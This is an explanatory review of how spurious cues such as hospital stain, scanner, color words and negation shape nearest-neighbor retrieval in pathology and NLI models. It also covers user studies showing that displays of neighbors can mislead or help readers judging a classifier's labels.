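Phikon-v2's index is far below the neutral 0.5, yet its neighbors give the right label for 95.4% of patches. This is possible because Camelyon has thousands of tumor and normal patches from both centers, so Phikon-v2 nearly always finds neighbors that match the query in both class and center. The index excludes these neighbors. The few that match in only one almost always share the query's center but not its class. A query from a hospital outside the reference set would have no neighbors that match in both, so the 95.4% accuracy may not hold for new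 hospitals.

The last column shows a weakness of the new index. On Camelyon, between 10% and 46% of patches count toward a model's score, and they are different patches for different models. The nearest informative neighbor is typically at about rank 149, far outside the 11 that the index considers. Grisi and colleagues therefore propose a margin that exists for every patch:

$$\frac{d_{\text{OS}} - d_{\text{SO}}}{d_{\text{OS}} + d_{\text{SO}}},$$

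where $d_{\text{SO}}$ and $d_{\text{OS}}$ are the average cosine distances to the five nearest neighbors of each kind. The margin is positive when tissue of the same class from another center is closer than tissue of another class from the same center. Virchow2's median is 0.20, which means that the wrong-class neighbors are typically 1.5 times as far away. Phikon-v2's is −0.21, so its wrong-class neighbors are typically only about two thirds as far away.

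The two measures rank the models in almost the same order, so the index isn't badly misleading about which models are better. But the margin also shows weak spots that an overall score hides. Even in GenBio-PathFM, the margin was zero or negative for 9.2% of patches, and in the worst model, Hibou-L, for 99.3%. DINOv2-B's median margin was 0.05, higher than that of 11 pathology models. Training on slides improved tumor recognition in all 20 models, but in many of them it seems to have strengthened the center's influence even more.

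The margin also predicts errors in trained classifiers. Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on sets in which center and label were increasingly correlated, then tested them on balanced sets. On all three PathoROB datasets they used, models with higher median margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 when the test patches came from the same centers as the training patches.

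### Fine-tuning against stain and scanner

Several groups have tried to reduce these effects by training a network further. Dehkharghanian and colleagues describe an early attempt by their group, which trained a network to rank similar slides without counting slides from the query's hospital as matches. Accuracy in identifying the hospital from the embeddings fell from 73% to 41% for lung slides and from 68% to 43% for brain slides.

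*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) presents SPECTRA, a method that uses PLISM, a public dataset of 46 human tissue types. PLISM contains neighboring slices of the same tissue, stained with 13 versions of the standard stain and scanned on seven scanners. The scans are aligned, so the same spot in the tissue is available in all 91 combinations of stain and scanner. In each training step, SPECTRA takes patches of 900 spots in two of these combinations. For each patch in one combination, the network has to pick out the patch of the same spot from the 900 in the other. All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so only the tissue can identify the right one. The training changes only added weights, which amount to less than 5% of the network's size.

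The team tested seven models on combinations with stains or scanners absent from fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the models picked out the same spot from 256 candidates 75% to 98% of the time when the scanner changed, and 56% to 83% of the time when the stain changed. Both scanners scanned the same physical slice, so the scanner comparison is the closest pathology comes to changing only the cue. For Midnight-12k, the most affected model, changing the scanner put a different piece of tissue first for a quarter of the queries. The stain comparison is less clean because it uses neighboring slices, which don't contain exactly the same cells. After fine-tuning, the figures rose to at least 99% across scanners and 88% to 93% across stains. The test used the same tissue as the training, so it shows that the method works for new stains and scanners, but not whether it works for new tissue.

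Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, fine-tuned ten models with their own recipe and raised the average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. The table compares the two studies' results for the five models they share. All scores use the PathoROB definition and are averaged over the same three datasets.

| Network | Before | After, Filiot and colleagues | After SPECTRA |
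|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Across its seven models, SPECTRA's gains ranged from 0.048 for Virchow2 to 0.366 for Phikon-v2. These gains are somewhat optimistic because the team used the PathoROB index to choose which version of each fine-tuned network to keep. Filiot and colleagues' similar scores are reassuring, but nobody outside their group can check how they got them because, as of September 2026, their preprint didn't describe the training data or objective.

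Their maps of Phikon-v2's embeddings show how large the change can be. Before fine-tuning, automatic clusters of Camelyon patches agreed partly with the medical center (0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but not with the presence of tumor (0.00). After fine-tuning, the agreement was 0.01 for the center and 0.67 for tumor. The fine-tuning used no slides from any of Camelyon's five centers.

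### What happened to class purity

The SPECTRA team also measured class purity, the share of all a query's nearest neighbors that have its class. On PathoROB's TCGA data, purity fell by 0.010 to 0.030 for every model, or one or two fewer same-class neighbors per query out of the 61 used there. The index can rise while purity falls, as a made-up change to the earlier example shows.

| Neighbors | Before | After |
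|---|---|---|
| Same class, same center | 20 | 12 |
| Same class, other center | 5 | 12 |
| Other class, same center | 20 | 8 |
| Other class, other center | 5 | 18 |
| PathoROB index | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Class purity | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The center has much less influence in the second column, but most of the wrong-class neighbors that dropped out were replaced by wrong-class neighbors from other centers. The neighbors in this column vary more in staining, and slightly fewer of them have correct labels.

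Scores also fell on a separate TCGA classification task, in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5.0 percentage points across those 20. Because of how TCGA collected its slides, the hospital often predicts the type of cancer, so a network that stops using the hospital should do worse there even if it recognizes tissue as well as before. Fine-tuning may also have erased useful biological detail, and the SPECTRA team couldn't separate the two explanations. Broad damage seems unlikely, because average scores for predicting gene expression and for classifying whole slides from another archive rose for all seven models, but a loss of some finer detail is quite possible.

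### A weaker cue, but still a cue

Fine-tuning weakens the influence of stain and scanner without removing it. At an index of about 0.9, roughly one in ten informative neighbors still comes from the query's center and has the wrong class. Some models remain much worse. Filiot and colleagues raised the older Phikon's score on Camelyon from 0.011 to 0.244, about half of what a random ranking would get. An embedding can also have a high index and still encode the center, as Virchow2's 95.7% accuracy at identifying centers shows. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, report a similar outcome for their add-on weights, with fewer signs of dataset-specific information. Kömen and colleagues found that more robust models and later corrections to the embeddings considerably reduced diagnostic errors but didn't eliminate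 them.

Trained classifiers may need less correction for stain and scanner differences than a nearest-neighbor vote does. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* describes controlled staining and scanning experiments on soft tissue tumors. Several foundation models still performed well in these experiments, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains.

Removing the query's hospital from the reference set wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because hospitals can share equipment. Three of Camelyon's five centers used the same scanner model, and the other two each had their own. In Filiot and colleagues' map of the original Phikon-v2, patches from the three centers merged into one cluster, while the other two centers formed separate clusters. A search that excluded one of the three centers could still return patches from the remaining two because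 of their shared scanner model, and the PathoROB index would count any with the right class as biological matches.

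## Neighbors matched on words and sentence patterns

A single word can be a spurious cue in text. The best-documented cases come from natural language inference, in which a model classifies how two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, relate. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment because it must be true. "The dogs want to catch a stick" is neutral because it might be true, and "The dogs are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction. Since the label describes how the two sentences relate, it shouldn't be predictable from the hypothesis alone.

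### Clues in crowd-written hypotheses

In the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a model can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. The corpus has about 550,000 training pairs. The premises are photo captions, and crowd workers wrote one hypothesis per label for every caption. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on only the hypotheses. It labeled 67.0% of the test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, got a similar result with a newer network, which reached 61.6% accuracy from hypotheses alone and 89.4% with both sentences.

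The clues come from the workers' habits. Workers can easily contradict a caption by denying it or writing that everyone is asleep. In Román Jaimes's counts, "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the training data, always in a contradiction, and 86% of the hypotheses with "is sleeping" are contradictions. Entailments tend to use general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", and neutral hypotheses often add a purpose. The dog example above comes from the instructions given to the workers and contains both patterns, so it may have encouraged them.

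Most of these words are rare. "Sleeping" appears in only 3.2% of contradictions, so the hypothesis-only classifier must have used many different clues. Some clues involve the whole sentence. For instance, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses.

Gururangan and colleagues warn that these clues are hard to remove. Deleting every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word only in neutral and entailed examples, making it a clue for those labels instead.

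### Two queries and their neighbors

Rajani and colleagues looked for such clues among retrieved neighbors. They trained BERT, a language model, on two sets of SNLI examples. The original set has 1,666 sentence pairs, and the augmented set adds an average of four edited versions of each pair, for a total of 8,330. Crowd workers made these counterfactual edits by changing one of the two sentences just enough to change the label. BERT reads the premise and hypothesis together and produces one embedding for both, so each neighbor is also a pair of sentences.

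In the first query from Rajani and colleagues, a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumps into the air, and the hypothesis is that his feet are not on the ground. This is an entailment, but BERT labeled it a contradiction after training on the original set. All four neighbors they show are contradictions that mention colors, for example in describing a boxer in purple shorts and a woman in a purple dress and black boots. After training on the augmented set, BERT labeled the query correctly.

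In the second query, the hypothesis is that one man has dressed up for a night out and the other has not. The correct label is neutral. BERT predicted this label after training on the original set but predicted contradiction after training on the augmented one. The table summarizes the 16 neighbors shown.

| Query | Training set | BERT's prediction | Neighbors' labels | Mention a color | Hypothesis has a negation |
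|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping man (entailment) | Original | Contradiction | 4 contradictions | 4 | 0 |
| Jumping man (entailment) | Augmented | Entailment | 4 entailments | 1 | 4 |
| Night out (neutral) | Original | Neutral | 3 neutral, 1 entailment | 2 | 0 |
| Night out (neutral) | Augmented | Contradiction | 3 contradictions, 1 entailment | 3 | 4 |

The one entailment in the last row is surely a labeling error, because its premise is that people are looking through microscopes and its hypothesis is that they are not.

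Rajani and colleagues concluded that BERT had first learned to associate colors with contradiction, and that the edits removed this association but introduced another between "not" and contradiction. They checked both with LIME, the word-attribution tool, which gave the color words high weight in the first wrong prediction and "not" the highest weight in the second. They also report that "not" occurs about 37% of the time in the original training set and 60% in the augmented one, and that BERT's accuracy on entailment examples with negation was 10% lower after training on the augmented set. Their explanation is plausible because an editor who has to reverse a sentence with the smallest possible change will often just add "not".

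### How strong is the evidence?

All four color neighbors mention both purple and black, but the query mentions neither. Only one shares a color with the query, orange. If color produced these matches, BERT must have grouped color words together. It could have done so if it learned in training that they all suggest the same label. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) show that spurious correlations can make even unrelated words cluster together in a text classifier's embeddings.

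But color words are common in descriptions of photographs, and Rajani and colleagues don't say how common they are in their training set. Of the 12 other neighbors shown, six mention a color. If half of all contradictions do, then four picked at random would all mention one about 6% of the time. BERT misclassified roughly a quarter of the examples, so there were probably more than 2,000 errors to choose from. If the neighbors were random contradictions, just 50 of those errors would give a 96% chance of finding at least one with four color-mentioning neighbors. Chance is a worse explanation for four neighbors that mention purple, because none of the other 12 does. Something about colors or clothes probably brought these four together, but a count over many queries would be much more convincing.

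The baseline matters for "not" as well. If 60% of all augmented examples contain it, four random neighbors would all contain it 13% of the time. But the percentages may describe something narrower, such as one label. The augmented set includes the original pairs, so about two thirds of the edited pairs would need to contain "not" to bring the total from 37% to 60%, which seems very high. Rajani and colleagues print eight suspected labeling errors, sampled at random from those they found in the augmented set, and none contains the word. The useful figure would be how often "not" occurs with each label, since a word that became more common under all three labels equally wouldn't predict any of them.

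Even a clear association in the data wouldn't prove that BERT used it. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, treats whether an association exists and whether the model uses it as separate questions, because a trained model may rely on only some of the associations available to it. LIME does address what the model used, but it explains the predicted label, not the distance between two embeddings. Rajani and colleagues also show LIME's output for only these two queries. *ExSum* (2022) points out that people who say a model relies on "not" mean that it does so in general, not just in a few chosen examples.

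The 10% drop in accuracy is the study's best evidence because it covers a whole group of examples. A comparison with entailments without negation would make this evidence stronger, since those might also have become harder for BERT after the augmented training. Rajani and colleagues don't report that comparison or the size of the group.

In their removal experiment, described earlier, removing the 30% of training examples retrieved most often, instead of 10%, lowered performance by another 6%, compared with another 4% for random removal. That could happen even if BERT ignored colors completely, so the experiment doesn't test the color cue.

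### Testing the words themselves

An easy way to test the color cue would be to delete "white" and "orange" from the query about the jumping man and run the search again. The query would still be an entailment, so if the purple contradictions disappeared from the top four, they would be spurious neighbors by the definition used here.

"Not" is harder to test because deleting it changes what a sentence means. Without it, the hypothesis in the same query becomes that the man's feet are on the ground, which contradicts the premise, so even a perfect network should retrieve different neighbors. A better test would keep the hypothesis and change the premise.

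Román Jaimes tested ordinary predictions by having a language model make small changes to premises so that the same hypothesis got a different label. He discarded any result that other language models didn't unanimously accept. A network trained on SNLI got both versions right for only 63.5% of these pairs. Adding the new pairs to its training raised this to 81.0%, with 88.4% accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples. The 63.5% doesn't measure only reliance on cue words, because getting two answers right is harder than getting one right. The same pairs could be used to test retrieval, by checking whether a query containing "not" still retrieves the same neighbors containing "not" after its premise changes.

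Some of the "not" neighbors may be good matches. After BERT is trained on the augmented set, the jumping man's four neighbors include a man and woman who are standing and therefore not sitting, and boys who are playing ball and therefore not dancing. In each case, the premise describes one activity and the hypothesis rules out another. Jumping similarly rules out having one's feet on the ground, so BERT may have matched the reasoning as well as the word. The "not" neighbors of the night-out query are much harder to defend, because their hypotheses contradict their premises and a neutral hypothesis doesn't.

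### When the hypothesis reuses the premise's words

Rajani and colleagues also tested BERT and RoBERTa, a similar network, on HANS, a set of artificial examples designed to expose reliance on sentence patterns. In HANS, the hypothesis is built from words in the premise but often doesn't follow from it. For example, "The doctor saw the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer saw the doctor".

Here the researchers trained both networks on ANLI, a collection of inference examples that people wrote to fool earlier models. They used the neighbors' vote only when the network's confidence fell below a threshold. The table shows percent accuracy on examples where the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise.

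| Hypothesis consists of | BERT | BERT with neighbors | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the premise, in any order | 23.3 | 25.4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| An unbroken run of words from the premise | 30.6 | 30.6 | 79.6 | 80.8 |
| A complete grammatical unit of the premise | 18.2 | 24.6 | 52.7 | 54.7 |

There were only two possible answers, so BERT did far worse than guessing. Consulting the neighbors helped a little, but most of the errors remained. This may be because the neighbors share the misleading pattern with the query, or because BERT was often too confident for the vote to be used. Rajani and colleagues don't show the neighbors for these examples, so it's hard to tell which. The choice of network made a much larger difference than the vote.

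### Deleting a word and counting the neighbors

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, used neighbors to measure the importance of individual words. Their method stores the embeddings of all training examples at several layers of a network, along with the label that the network predicts for each example. For a new input, it finds the 75 nearest neighbors at each layer. The conformity score is the share of all these neighbors whose stored label matches the prediction. The method then deletes one word, searches again and computes

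$$\text{importance}(w_i) = c(x) - c(x_{-i}),$$

where $c(x)$ is the conformity of the full input and $c(x_{-i})$ is its conformity, for the same predicted label, without word *i*. The network for SNLI uses two layers, which makes 150 neighbors in total. If 144 of them support "contradiction" and only 60 do after the deletion, conformity falls from 0.96 to 0.40 and the word's importance is 0.56.

Wallace and colleagues applied this to the SNLI validation examples that contain one of Gururangan and colleagues' cue words. They ranked the words in each input by importance, with 1 as the most important. For comparison, they also ranked words by how much deleting them lowered the network's ordinary confidence. The table gives the average ranks for some of the cue words.

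| Word | Label it suggests | Rank by conformity | Rank by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | Contradiction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| cat | Contradiction | 1.42 | 3.62 |
| sleeping | Contradiction | 1.64 | 2.34 |
| no | Contradiction | 2.53 | 5.74 |
| tall | Neutral | 1.09 | 2.61 |
| outside | Entailment | 4.08 | 4.80 |

By both measures, "nobody" was the most important word in every contradiction that contained it. Cue words generally ranked higher under conformity, which Wallace and colleagues take as a sign that it is better at exposing learned biases. But this assumes that the network relies on the cue words, and no independent measurement shows how much it relies on each one.

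A high rank also doesn't prove that the network took a shortcut. If the premise describes a boy in a swimming pool and the hypothesis is that nobody is in the pool, "nobody" makes the hypothesis false, so a network that interpreted both sentences correctly should also rank it high. Wrong predictions are more revealing. In one example, the premise describes a man in a blue shirt, the hypothesis is that he is wearing a black shirt, and the network predicts entailment. The method assigns high importance to "wearing" instead of the color, which should have decided the answer.

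This method comes closer to testing for spurious neighbors than LIME does, because it changes the query and searches again. But it counts labels without checking which examples were retrieved. Suppose all 150 neighbors of a query are contradictions about sleeping, and deleting "sleeping" replaces them with 150 contradictions about cats. Conformity stays at 1, so the word gets an importance of 0, even though every original neighbor was retrieved because of it. As with the cow on the beach, a cue can't be detected from the labels if it only determines which correctly labeled examples come first.

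Listing the neighbors would solve that problem, but Wallace and colleagues found that people couldn't interpret the examples their method retrieved for SNLI. They used an older type of network and the full corpus, so this doesn't contradict Rajani and colleagues' clearer examples, but it suggests that some sets of neighbors may show no visible pattern.

### Word overlap in newer embeddings

Recent studies have found that many text embeddings are sensitive to shared wording, not just to a few words that suggest a label. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sets of three sentences. One set contains a sentence about people standing near a table with open pizza boxes, a paraphrase of it, and a nearly identical sentence in which the boxes are closed. A model passes if its embeddings of the first two sentences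 are closer to each other than either is to the third.

Rizwan and colleagues tested general language models and two dedicated embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM. The embedding models were nearly perfect when the third sentence named a different person or place, but did poorly when it changed only an attribute, such as open to closed, or a relation, such as inside to outside. The test is slightly stricter than retrieval, because a model can fail when the paraphrase is too close to the third sentence even if the original sentence isn't.

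This applies directly to a classifier that uses a ready-made embedding. If the labels were "open" and "closed" and the reference set contained the other two sentences, the nearest example could easily have the wrong label. This wouldn't happen with a label such as "food", since all three sentences would share it.

In *Computation Over Geometry*, independent researcher Deng (2026) ran a similar test on pairs of sentences, some of which were paraphrases. Deng matched the amount of shared wording between paraphrases and non-paraphrases, so counting shared words could not tell them apart. Ready-made embeddings typically gave a paraphrase a higher similarity than a non-paraphrase only 55% to 65% of the time, where chance is 50%. When Llama 3, Mistral and the larger Qwen2.5 language models read both sentences together, a simple classifier trained on their internal states scored the paraphrase higher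 about 90% to 96% of the time. For several other language models, the figure was between 75% and 89%.

BERT also reads the premise and hypothesis together, so this weakness needn't affect how well it judges the relation between them. But a search compares the query's embedding with stored embeddings that BERT computed separately, so shared wording could still influence which training pairs are closest.

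Training on labels can reduce this influence. Deng trained three small embedding models on the paraphrase task and raised their scores to between 87% and 93%, but their scores on a separate set of duplicate questions fell, in one case from 81% to 70%. They had apparently learned something specific to the paraphrase data rather than a better general representation of meaning. Rajani and colleagues' BERT had also been trained on labels. The night-out query shares hardly any content words with its four "not" neighbors, so a learned link between "not" and contradiction explains those matches better than general word overlap does.

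Evidence from document search is less relevant. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied systems that embed a question and look for the closest document. They tested each system on 250 questions, using documents that named a person or thing either in the same form as the question or in a different one, such as "US" and "United States". Two of the systems, Contriever and Dragon+, clearly favored the same form, with *t* statistics of 14.37 and 16.62. The average preference was about as large as its standard deviation across questions (0.9 and 1.05 standard deviations).

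In a harsher test, one document repeated the name but didn't answer the question, while the other had the answer in the middle of unrelated sentences. Eight systems chose the document with the answer at most 8.0% of the time. But that document was also longer and gave the answer later, and both traits lowered scores in separate tests, so repeated wording wasn't the only cause.

Questions and documents are very different kinds of text, and neither has a class label. If a name appears equally often under every label in a reference set, preferring exact matches may change which examples the classifier retrieves without changing its answer much. This preference would do more harm if the name appeared mostly with one label, as the word "nobody" does in SNLI.

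## Why spurious neighbors look convincing to readers

Most of the evidence above comes from researchers who edited inputs or counted neighbors over many queries. An ordinary user sees only one query and perhaps five neighbors, so a spurious neighbor can easily look like a good reason for the prediction.

### Five cows in a meadow

Suppose the query is a photograph of a cow in a meadow, and the classifier shows five stored photographs of cows in meadows. A reader would probably find this convincing even if the network had matched the grass. Cows and grass usually appear together in the data, so matching on grass mostly retrieves cows, which have the right label. The reader compares whole photographs that do look alike, and the display doesn't show which shared feature produced the match. Because the label is "cow", the reader assumes it was the cow. If the network had matched an invisible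 camera trace, looking more closely wouldn't help. The display also lacks a cow on a beach or a horse in a meadow, either of which would help the reader separate the animal from the grass.

The five photographs are weak evidence of whether a network matched the cow or the grass. Suppose nine in ten stored cows stand on grass, and 19 in 20 stored photographs of grass have a cow in them. One network retrieves cows at random and ignores the grass, while another retrieves grass at random and ignores the cows. The first shows five cows on grass 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and the second 77% of the time (0.95⁵). A reader who initially thought the two networks equally likely should now put the chance of the grass network at 57%. The photographs therefore slightly favor the grass, although most people would take them as evidence for the cow. A single cow on a beach among the five would rule out the grass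 network, and a single horse in a meadow would rule out the cow network.

Several user studies test parts of this argument, but none of the six studies of neighbor displays described below included a known spurious cue. Some of the classifiers' errors may have involved one, but the researchers didn't record which, so applying the results to spurious neighbors is an inference. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports a 200-person study that did plant cues. Participants who saw the training examples with the most estimated influence on a prediction didn't conclusively reject the flawed model, even when warned about possible cues. Those examples need not be the query's nearest neighbors.

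### How often people accept wrong labels

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, asked 320 lay people to accept or reject a network's labels for photographs. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence. One group also saw the three nearest training photographs from the predicted class, and other groups saw heatmaps that highlighted parts of the query. Some photographs had been slightly altered to fool the network, and overall about two thirds of the labels were wrong.

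On ImageNet's mostly familiar classes, people shown neighbors were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 72.4% for those shown no explanation. On dog breeds, neighbors lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%, a statistically significant drop. Both groups scored lower on dogs than the roughly 67% they would have got by rejecting every label. Before each question, everyone also saw a short definition and three random, confidently classified photographs of the predicted class, so the comparison measures what the nearest photographs add to a general impression of the class.

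The difference between the two tasks makes sense, because neighbors help a reader spot an error only if the reader knows which differences matter. In one example, the network labeled a bee-eater "lorikeet", and the neighbors were real lorikeets, with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. But the neighbors of an altered dog photograph often showed a breed almost identical to the right one, and people tended to agree with the wrong label.

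Neighbors were more helpful on unaltered photographs. When the researchers weighted these to match how often the network is right in practice, people shown neighbors were 82.9% accurate on dogs, slightly better than automatically accepting labels above a confidence cutoff (81.1%). Most labels in that mix are right, so any display that makes people accept more labels will raise accuracy. But neighbors also had a 2.7-point lead when right and wrong labels counted equally, so accepting more labels can't explain all of the benefit.

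Eleven machine-learning researchers also did the ImageNet task. The six who were shown neighbors were right 76.7% of the time, about the same as lay people shown neighbors. The five who were shown heatmaps were right 68.0% of the time. No researcher worked without an explanation, so these results don't show whether neighbors helped them.

The clearest figures on wrong labels come from Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*. They analyzed responses from 709 people, about 60 per display for each of two image collections, ImageNet and the CUB200 birds. Exactly half of the labels in the test pool were wrong. One group saw up to five neighbors from an ordinary nearest-neighbor classifier. Two other groups saw displays from EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, classifiers that re-rank the 50 nearest photographs by comparing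 small patches. These displays marked the five pairs of patches that decided each match. The table gives the results for birds in percent.

| Display | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 89.9 | 58.8 | 65.5 |
| Ordinary neighbors | 96.3 | 66.8 | 64.8 |
| Neighbors with marked patches, EMD-Corr | 84.9 | 49.7 | 67.6 |
| Neighbors with marked patches, CHM-Corr | 86.0 | 46.6 | 69.7 |

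The 96.3 and 49.7 are calculated from the overall accuracies, using the even split of right and wrong labels. Compared with people who had no explanation, those with ordinary neighbors accepted more of both the right and the wrong labels, so they were more trusting but no better at telling the two apart. A follow-up study, *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), reports that people accepted 81.5% of wrong bird labels, but that figure matches the earlier study's acceptance rate for right and wrong labels together.

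The comparison with the group that saw no explanation isn't perfectly fair, because each group judged a different classifier's predictions on different photographs. The ordinary neighbor group also saw a different confidence score, the share of the 20 nearest photographs that had the predicted label. These differences may explain why the ImageNet results contradict the 2021 study. On ImageNet, people without an explanation did best, at 81.6%, and those with ordinary neighbors did worst, at 75.8%.

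Nguyen and colleagues (2022) suggest that neighbors mislead people because a nearest-neighbor search finds similar-looking photographs whether or not the label is right. In one case, the classifiers mistook a *Sayornis* for an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw the ordinary neighbors accepted the label, while all three who saw CHM-Corr's marked patches rejected it.

A flycatcher that looks like another bird isn't necessarily a spurious neighbor. But if people accept two thirds of wrong labels when the neighbors look similar, they seem unlikely to object to similar-looking neighbors when the label is right, since they would have no error to notice. People in these studies judged only whether the label was correct, so the results don't show what they thought the network had matched.

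### Does it help to mark the match?

The 2022 study also tested whether people benefit from knowing which parts of the photographs matched. Some groups saw the same re-ranked neighbors and labels without the marks showing the matching parts. For birds, accuracy was 69.7% with CHM-Corr's marks and 65.7% without them. With EMD-Corr, it was 67.6% and 64.1%. Both differences were statistically significant, which supports the claim that readers are less accurate when a display doesn't show why the neighbors matched.

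On ImageNet, the marks made no significant difference, perhaps because people already know what objects like toasters look like and don't need help comparing them. On birds, people who saw the marks accepted fewer correct labels than people who saw no explanation.

The researchers suspect that people rejected more labels partly because some marks fell on the background or other uninformative patches. If so, the marks may have exposed a few spurious matches. But the researchers didn't compare displays with and without background marks, so this is a guess. Like other attributions, marks also can't identify a spurious cue that lies on the object itself.

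### The reader's own reasons

Readers sometimes supply a reason that a display hasn't given them. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) describes a study in which 11 physicians and three medical students classified single heartbeats with a network's help. They thought aloud while using three displays. One highlighted the parts of the heartbeat that LIME rated as important, and the other two showed the 50 nearest training heartbeats, from any class.

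With the highlights, participants often abandoned their first assessment and looked for something in the heartbeat that would justify the network's wrong answer. With the neighbors, ten of the 14 explained the network's behavior using medical features they saw in the retrieved heartbeats. One physician said, "It's this elevation and this space that's making it think ventricular." The physician may be right, but the neighbors only show that the heartbeats share an elevation, and the network could have matched on something else that usually accompanies it. Experts can probably think of a plausible medical reason faster than lay readers can, which may make experts easier to mislead when the real cue is irrelevant.

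Neighbors can change how people classify the query itself. In *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) showed 149 people photographs of baseball and other subjects, mainly other sports. For each photograph, participants said whether it was about baseball and predicted whether a classifier would label it as baseball. Without neighbors, their own baseball judgments were correct for about 98% of the photographs. One group was then shown each photograph's four nearest neighbors, and the accuracy of its own judgments fell from 98.9% to 92.4% in the next block of 20 photographs and was 93.4% in the last.

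The researchers chose photographs whose neighbors often came from the other class, so the effect would probably be smaller in an ordinary collection. They also found the neighbors on a two-dimensional t-SNE map rather than in the full embedding. Still, the neighbors made people worse at an easy task. A blurry brown animal might also look more like a cow to someone who sees it beside five cows, even if the network matched the photographs by their grass.

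The same neighbors did help people predict the classifier's answers. In the last block, people who saw neighbors predicted 14.3 of 20 answers correctly, compared with 12.8 for those who didn't. But assuming the classifier was always right would have scored about 14, because it was right on 14 of the 20 photographs. People did better when more of the neighbors agreed with the classifier's answer. They apparently treated the neighbors as votes, which works even if they don't know why the neighbors are close. A reader could therefore become quite good at predicting a classifier that matches grass and still believe that it recognizes cows.

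### When neighbors give the cue away

Neighbors can also reveal a spurious cue. In one example from the 2022 study, a nearest-neighbor classifier labeled an ibex "parachute" after retrieving parachutes against a cloudy blue sky. A reader can easily see both the error and the sky that the photographs share. Rajani and colleagues likewise suspected that color and negation words were spurious cues after reading the neighbors of wrong predictions. A heatmap of the ibex photograph might highlight the sky, but it wouldn't show that the sky had led the network to parachutes.

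The heartbeat study gives this view some experimental support. Participants agreed with 73% of the network's wrong predictions when they saw the highlights, but only 48% when they saw the neighbors. They agreed with 64% of its right predictions with the highlights and 70% with the neighbors, so the neighbors didn't just make them more skeptical. The neighbors also prompted useful questions about the data. Some nearly identical heartbeats had different labels, probably because the original annotators could see the heartbeats before and after each one. One participant wanted to know why certain abnormal-looking heartbeats were labeled "normal".

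The study was small, with 14 people judging four wrong predictions per display, and it had no condition without an explanation. Participants often asked for more information instead of disagreeing outright. But unlike the bird and dog displays, this display included neighbors from every class. When 20 of 50 neighbors have another label, the reader has an obvious reason to ask what the groups have in common.

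The dispute over whether neighbors expose or hide cues mostly reflects different circumstances. Readers are most likely to notice a cue that is visible, unusual for the class, repeated across several neighbors and shown beside an obviously wrong label. The table applies these conditions to some cases from earlier sections. Its last column is a prediction, since nobody has tested readers on these displays.

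| Query and neighbors | Cue visible | Label obviously wrong | Cue unusual for the label | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibex with parachutes in a blue sky | Yes | Yes | No | Suspects the sky |
| Cow on a beach with beach cows | Yes | No | Yes | May wonder about the beach |
| Cow in a meadow with meadow cows | Yes | No | No | Credits the cow |
| Prostate cancer with others from the same hospital | Barely | No | No | Credits the tissue |
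| Photograph with others from the same type of camera | No | Sometimes | No | Credits the subject |

Published examples tend to resemble the first row because researchers look for errors and print the neighbors that make the cause clear. Users mostly see correct predictions, so the cases they see will more often resemble the last three rows. Checking the neighbors of many wrong predictions is therefore a reasonable way to look for cues, but finding nothing odd among the neighbors of a single correct prediction is very weak evidence that there is no cue.

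### Displays that could help

One option is to include neighbors from rival classes. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 60 people judging bird labels. Participants were 54.6% accurate when they saw five neighbors from the predicted class, and 64.6% accurate when they saw one neighbor from each of the five most probable classes. Both displays had the same number of photographs, so the improvement came from which photographs were shown.

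The same display could help with spurious cues, though the study didn't test this. If the nearest cow, camel and horse to a query photo taken on a beach are all on beaches too, the reader can see that the background affects the ranking whatever the animal. But when the query is a cow on a beach, the nearest cow may always be on a beach as well, so the reader might never see a cow anywhere else. Adding the nearest cow that isn't on a beach would solve this, if someone has annotated the backgrounds.

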